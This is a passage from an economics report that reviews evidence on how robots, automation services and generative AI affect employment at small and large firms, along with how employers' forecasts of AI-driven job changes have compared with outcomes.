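The Finnish study is the closest earlier evidence on smaller firms. It has one of the stronger designs because it compares firms that got a subsidy with firms that were turned down, and both had wanted to invest. Hirvonen and colleagues matched firms with similar applications using the text of officials' evaluation reports. Each euro of subsidy led to about €1.30 of investment in technology such as robots, laser cutters and CNC machines. A typical subsidy of €100,000 led to 2.3 new jobs over five years, or one job for every €43,000.

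The new technology had no clear effect on the skill mix, as measured by the share of highly educated workers, average years of education and the share of production workers. Work did change in smaller ways. At one piston manufacturer, for example, production staff had to learn to use a robot and a new CNC machine.

Hirvonen and colleagues attribute the hiring to firms using technology to make new products rather than to make the same product more cheaply. The piston manufacturer bought its machines to make larger and more effective pistons, which its old equipment could not produce. In the subsidy applications, 91% of firms gave reasons such as new products or changing demand. Most of the firms made specialised parts in small batches, so they had less to gain from replacing workers than firms with long production runs would.

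These results apply to firms that were already close to investing, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for steel, cement or high-volume assembly. The subsidy could also have helped firms hire by easing their finances, although the researchers found similar results for firms that automated without a subsidy. They did not rule out job losses elsewhere in the economy.

### How adopters can grow while their industry shrinks

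In a hypothetical industry, two firms each have 100 workers and make 100 units. One buys robots that raise its output per worker by 25%. It cuts its price and takes 40 units of sales from the other.

| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot buyer | 100 | 100 | 140 | 112 |
| Rival | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Industry | 200 | 200 | 200 | 172 |

The robot buyer has 12% more workers, but the industry has lost 28 jobs because each unit that changed hands now takes less labour. For the industry to keep all 200 jobs, the robot buyer would have to sell another 35 units without taking sales from the rival, so total sales would have to grow by 17.5%.

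Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern in France. They measured how much each firm's products overlapped with those of robot buyers, then compared firms in the same main industry that faced different amounts of competition from robot buyers. A 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment.

To estimate the effect on the whole industry, they combined the gains at adopters with the losses from competition:

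gain at adopters = 0.20 × 3.5% = 0.7%

loss from competitors' robots = 0.156 × 25% = 3.9%

net change = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%

The 0.20 is the adopters' share of employment, and 3.5% is their average gain, weighted towards larger firms, in a model that accounts for competitors' robots. The 25% is the estimated loss if competitors' adoption rose from zero to 100%. The 0.156 is lower than 0.20 because an adopter does not compete with itself.

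The net figure is uncertain. The 95% range for the loss from competition alone is about 0.6% to 7.2%. The net fall is about 1.2% in the online appendix, with controls for broader industry groups. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

Firms that did not adopt also had losses in Spain and Italy. Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot users account for half of an industry's sales, non-adopters have 10% fewer jobs than they would in a world without robots, and more of them close. Bisio and colleagues found that Italian non-adopters lost sales and jobs, with a weak negative effect on employment across the sector.

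In Britain, Baksy and colleagues found the opposite. Employment rose at adopters' competitors and in the industry as a whole, although the statistical strength of the industry-wide result depended on how they defined a wave of adoption. Strong demand could explain both increases if it led one plant to buy a robot and its competitor to hire. The French method is less open to this problem because it compares firms within the same industry. But there may also be a real difference between the countries, for instance if British plants won orders from foreign competitors.

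Robots affected most small manufacturers through competition from firms that used them. In France, only 37 of the 34,280 firms with 10 or fewer employees bought robots, so a small workshop was far more likely to lose an order to a firm with robots than to use robots itself.

### What happened to individual workers

A firm's headcount can rise while some of its existing workers lose their jobs. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, followed individual Dutch workers and found that those whose employer automated lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over the next five years. Losses were larger for workers in smaller firms, older workers and those with a middle level of education.

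The 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, which put the loss at 10%, covers 35,567 firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. It measures automation by their spending on automation services from outside specialists. These services included self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, so the study covers much more than factories. A firm had an automation event when the share of its costs spent on these services was at least three times its usual level.

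The researchers compared workers who had been at an automating firm for at least three years with similar workers at firms that had their own automation event at least five years later. This avoids a comparison with firms that never automate, which were growing more slowly anyway.

Workers' losses grew from about 1% of annual earnings in the year of the automation event to 3% four years later. By then, 12.5% of the remaining workers were leaving in a year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. The total loss was about €4,000 per worker, and benefits replaced only 15% of it. Workers also spent about 13 more days without a job over the five years. Those days amount to less than 4% of one year, so a drop in daily pay too small for the study to detect reliably may explain some of the remaining loss.

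The larger losses for workers in small firms are compatible with the job growth at small adopters in Portugal and Italy if small firms replace some of their long-serving staff and hire other people as they expand. Someone whose task disappears at a ten-person firm may also have no other post there to move into. The evidence on firm size is not especially strong, because the survey under-represented smaller firms and, according to the 2020 draft, there was not always enough data to separate the groups.

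People who had been with the firm for less than three years had no loss on average. They may have adapted more easily, or the firm may have hired them with the new system in mind. American payroll data since ChatGPT show almost the reverse, an employment shortfall among young workers. But that shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring, which the Dutch study would not capture because it followed only people who already had a job.

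A second Dutch study, *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), shows that the type of work matters too. It used data from 2009 to 2020 on robots specifically. After a firm adopted robots, its blue-collar workers in routine or replaceable tasks had lower earnings and employment, while workers whose tasks robots did not affect directly gained. About half of these differences arose because adopters hired people with higher earning potential, especially in the jobs that robots did not affect. Ignoring these hiring differences would make the effect of robots look about twice as large as it was.

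### What carries over to generative AI

Robots went mainly to large firms, whereas generative AI has spread much more evenly. A French manufacturer with 250 to 5,000 employees was about 140 times as likely to buy a robot as one with 10 or fewer. In the 2026 US Census survey, firms with at least 250 employees were only 1.7 times as likely to use AI as firms with one to four. The French figure counts purchases over six years and the US figure counts use within two weeks, but that difference cannot explain so large a contrast. Cost probably explains it, since a single robot costs about €100,000, while the heavy AI spenders in the Ramp study, with 27 workers on average, initially paid about $900 a month.

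A small firm is therefore more likely to adopt AI than it was to adopt robots, but that does not necessarily protect its jobs. If both firms in the invented industry had bought robots and sold the same amount as before, each would have needed only 80 workers. The industry would have lost 40 jobs instead of 28, and neither firm would have grown at the other's expense. Sales would have to rise by 25% to bring all the jobs back. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could not reveal these losses, because both firms would be adopters.

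While adoption is uneven, job growth at firms that use AI is weak evidence about total employment. Heavy AI spenders in the Ramp study had a job gain of about 10%, almost the same as French firms that bought robots, and those French firms' industries probably lost jobs overall.

The tasks also differ, since robots mostly took over physical work in factories, while generative AI affects office work in every sector. Hirvonen and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply to office technology. Tiedtke's results for data-processing machines are more relevant and also show gains in small firms. However, the estimates for highly educated workers in those firms turned negative for these machines, but were not statistically significant. That group includes many people whose work generative AI can do.

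The Dutch study is a more useful comparison because it also looked at firms that suddenly spent much more on computers. Bessen and colleagues found that workers at these firms did not lose earnings or leave more often. A ChatGPT subscription resembles a computer in that staff can use it for many tasks, whereas a bespoke AI system is more like the automation services that Dutch firms bought from specialists. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, job cuts were likewise much more common at firms with bespoke AI than at those with only generic tools. The comparison is rough, and it will become less apt as off-the-shelf agents take over whole processes.

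The most direct lesson is probably that automation's effects take years to build. Dutch workers' annual losses tripled between the year of automation and the fourth year after it, and in large Portuguese firms the fall in hours grew from about 4% in the first year to 25% after five. The American Census survey covered AI's effects over six months, and the British survey covered about 12 months. If AI affects jobs as slowly as earlier automation did, those surveys would have missed most of its effect.

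## What do employers expect next, and how good have their forecasts been?

Most executives say AI has not changed their staff numbers so far, but many expect it to within three years. Most earlier forecasts of this kind predicted more change than happened in the time they covered.

### What executives expect over three years

The broadest set of forecasts comes from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys. Just over 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. Only 63% expected no effect on employment over the next three years, while 26% expected a fall. Outside Australia, responses are weighted by the firm's employment, so large firms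 count for more.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Sales per employee | Employment | Output (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% | +0.8% |
| United States | +2.3% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| United Kingdom | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| Germany | +0.9% | −0.1% | +0.8% |
| Australia | +0.9% | +0.1% | +1.0% |

The researchers calculated output by adding the other two figures, rather than asking about it. The figures therefore have to fit the accounting rule for employment (before rounding, 0.76 − 1.44 = −0.68), so the fit does not test the forecasts.

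The rule is more useful when applied to single industries. Executives in British hotels and restaurants expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.2% and cut employment by 1.8%, which implies that AI would reduce their sales by 0.6%. Few of them can have expected that. Some may have blamed AI for job cuts they were planning because of wage costs.

The average also depends on counting every expected cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. If the 8% of executives who gave that answer expected cuts of 15%, the overall expected fall would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

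Employers expected about two-thirds of the fall to come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more people leaving. In a firm that shrinks from 300 employees to 297, that would mean two fewer hires and one extra departure. This split is uncertain because probably only about 100 firms answered the question. It went only to a sixth of the British sample, and only to firms that expected a fall.

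In spring 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the winter they expected a cut of 1.4%. They also raised their forecast for growth in sales per employee from 1.5% to 1.9%, but this didn't offset the larger job cuts, so the implied gain in output fell from 0.7% to 0.5%.

In a follow-up survey in March 2026, American executives expected AI to reduce their firms' hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for those without (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*). These percentages refer to hiring levels, so the effect on headcount could be tiny. If a firm with 100 employees normally hires 20 people a year, a 1% reduction means one fewer hire every five years. More than half of the respondents planned to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026.

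Barrero and colleagues think their estimates are on the pessimistic side because they leave out jobs at firms that do not exist yet and the extra demand that higher productivity creates. But executives may have overlooked the business their firms could lose to rivals that use AI, which would make the estimates too optimistic.

### What small firms expect

In the British part of *Firm Data on AI*, smaller firms expected proportionally smaller job losses. The expected effect on employment was 0.2 percentage points more negative for each increase of about 2.7 times in the number of employees (one log unit). The average British firm expected employment to fall by 0.9% over three years, weighting all firms equally and including some answers from early 2025. If that average applies to a firm with 100 employees, roughly the panel median, a firm with 20 would expect a fall of about 0.6%, or one job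 for every eight or nine such firms, and a firm with 2,000 would expect a fall of about 1.5%.

American finance chiefs at larger firms also gave more negative forecasts for 2026, while those at small firms expected hardly any change. Larger British firms expected higher productivity gains too, by about 0.15 points per log unit of firm size. Together the two slopes imply that AI would raise output by nearly the same percentage in firms of every size, with larger firms needing fewer people to produce it. The British panel excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, so it has no forecasts for the smallest firms.

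The British Chambers of Commerce survey of early 2026 does include them. Bharier and colleagues found that over 90% of AI users had seen no effect on staffing in the past 12 months, but only 77% expected none in the next 12. The published rates for firms with and without training plans imply that about 10% expected a cut, compared with about 6% that had reported one in the past year. Another 6% expected an increase, and most of the rest were unsure. The drop in the share expecting no effect therefore partly reflects more expected cuts and partly greater uncertainty.

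In 2024, 65% of small American businesses expected AI to change their staff's roles, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *For Small Businesses, Optimism About AI Outweighs Concern*. The share was 72% in retail and 54% in services. Only 40% of the businesses had tried AI tools, so many expected changes from software they had never used.

That forecast had no deadline, so it cannot be proven wrong, but its progress can be checked roughly. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published in October, 66% of small businesses used AI. In the survey by the Chamber's foundation, 73% of AI users reported an impact on roles. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that AI has affected roles in 48% of all small businesses. The foundation's more concrete measure, employees taking on new responsibilities, gives only 14% to 25%.

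The Chamber's October report also calls AI "a job growth engine for small businesses", because 47% of respondents said it was creating jobs and 6% said it was letting them cut staff. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its 47% figure is about 20 times the share of firms using AI that told the Census Bureau the previous winter that AI had raised their employment. The figure also seems at odds with PYMNTS's November 2026 finding that 60% of small businesses using AI do more work without adding staff.

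Small firms' general hiring plans show no sign of a retreat so far. *Small Business Economic Trends* (Dunkelberg and Wade, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey of National Federation of Independent Business members, the share of small-business owners planning to add jobs over the next three months exceeded the share planning to cut them by 18 percentage points. Thirty-six percent had openings they could not fill. The question on hiring plans does not mention AI, and the 18-point gap might have been wider without AI.

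### How earlier forecasts turned out

Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives deserve some trust because they forecast their own firms' growth well. When one firm predicted employment growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth over the next year was on average 4.7 points higher. This record is useful, but executives can base one-year staffing forecasts on orders and budgets. Forecasting a new technology's effects over three years is much harder, and the record on AI is short.

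| What employers forecast | Forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes staff numbers within six months (US AI users, winter 2023–24) | 12.6% | 4.3% (winter 2025–26) |
| AI reduces headcount within a year (McKinsey respondents, summer 2025) | 32% | 14% (2026) |
| Use AI by autumn 2026 (US firms, spring 2026) | 22% | 25% (early November 2026) |

The first row comes from the Census Bureau's two AI supplements. In the winter of 2023–24, Bonney and colleagues found that 5.4% of AI-using firms had changed their staff numbers because of AI in the previous six months. For the next six months, 6.5% expected an increase and 6.1% a decrease. Two years later, only 4.3% of AI-using firms reported an increase or a decrease.

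The forecast looks about three times too high, but the comparison is rough. The forecast covered a period that ended in the summer of 2024, while the second supplement covered a period more than a year later. By then the U.S. Census Bureau had also broadened its question on AI use, which probably added many light users with little reason to change their staffing. The forecast also included firms that only expected to use AI, while the result covers firms that already did.

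Counting all firms, including those without AI, gives a different picture:

result, 2023–24 = 5.4% × 5% ≈ 0.3%

forecast = 12.6% × 5 to 10% ≈ 0.6 to 1.3%

result, 2025–26 = 4.3% × 18% ≈ 0.8%

The second number in each line is the share of firms using AI. The forecast uses a range because firms' plans implied that AI use would grow but stay below 10% in autumn 2024. On this basis, AI-related staffing changes nearly tripled and reached the forecast range, but more than a year late. Some of the rise comes from the broader definition of AI use.

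Forecasts about tasks follow the same pattern. In the first supplement, 26.6% of firms using AI had it doing tasks that workers used to do, and 34.4% expected this within six months. In the second supplement, only about 10% of firms using AI had it doing such tasks, although the share of all firms that did rose from about 1.3% to 1.8%.

The second row has a clearer time frame. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in mid-2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, and 14% reported a reduction a year later. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents reported little or no change, a category that could include small cuts. The shares do not show whether the organisations that predicted cuts were the ones that made them. The poll is also not specific to small firms, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI.

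In 2026, 39% of McKinsey's respondents expected cuts over the next year. If these forecasts come true at the same rate as those made in 2025, about 17% will report cuts. If none of those organisations had already made cuts the year before, 31% would have reduced headcount within two years, almost exactly the share that in 2025 expected to do so within one. The 2025 respondents may therefore have been right about how many organisations would make cuts but expected them too soon.

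British figures suggest a similar pattern, though the forecast and the outcome come from different surveys. In autumn 2025, one in six employers expected AI to reduce their headcount, according to the CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff. In June 2026, 4% of businesses using AI told the Office for National Statistics that it had reduced theirs. The New York Fed's surveys can't be used to check employers' forecasts, because its August forecasts cover the next six months and the following year's results cover the six months after that.

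Some employers predict smaller job losses than they report. In S&P Global's worldwide poll, the net balance for employment worsened from zero in 2024 to −5 in 2025, yet firms forecast a smaller net loss for 2026. They also expected AI to help their revenue more than it had the year before, which may explain why they expected fewer cuts.

Productivity forecasts in Britain have also been higher than the results so far. The executives in the Bank of England's panel had forecast a gain of 1.9% over three years, or about 0.6% a year. In November 2026 the Bank reported that firms in the same panel put the gain over the past three years at around 0.5%, up from 0.3% in the previous winter's survey. Heaton (2026), whose firm sells technology advice to businesses, notes in *Half a per cent in three years* that the Bank translates this into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. The forecast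 still has about two years to run, and gains may speed up, but they would have to do so considerably to meet it.

### Newer tools and older forecasts

AI's effect on jobs could still grow even where employers' forecasts proved too high, because the tools have changed since those forecasts were made. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate would mean roughly an eightfold increase in the 11 months or so since the executives in *Firm Data on AI* gave their forecasts. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on some tasks.

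METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a small firm needs more than a 50% success rate. If an AI agent prepares a company's monthly accounts and gets half of them wrong, the bookkeeper has to check everything and saves little time. If the agent gets 99% right and flags the doubtful entries, the bookkeeper can check only those. The time saved may therefore stay small for years and then rise quickly, even if the model improves steadily, so a job cut that an owner predicted too early could still happen later.

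Few small firms were using AI to automate workflows with little human involvement when they answered these surveys. In May 2026, only about 3% of workers in small American firms used AI mainly in this way. Owners who have never used an AI agent have little to base a forecast on.

Employers have also underestimated how fast AI would spread. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in spring 2026 about 18% of American firms used AI and 22% expected to by autumn. The actual share in early November was 25%. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected use across the four countries to rise only from 69% to 75% over three years, although in Britain it had just risen from 61% to 71% in less than a year. If the share of firms using AI that cut staff stays the same, faster adoption alone will increase the number of firms making cuts.
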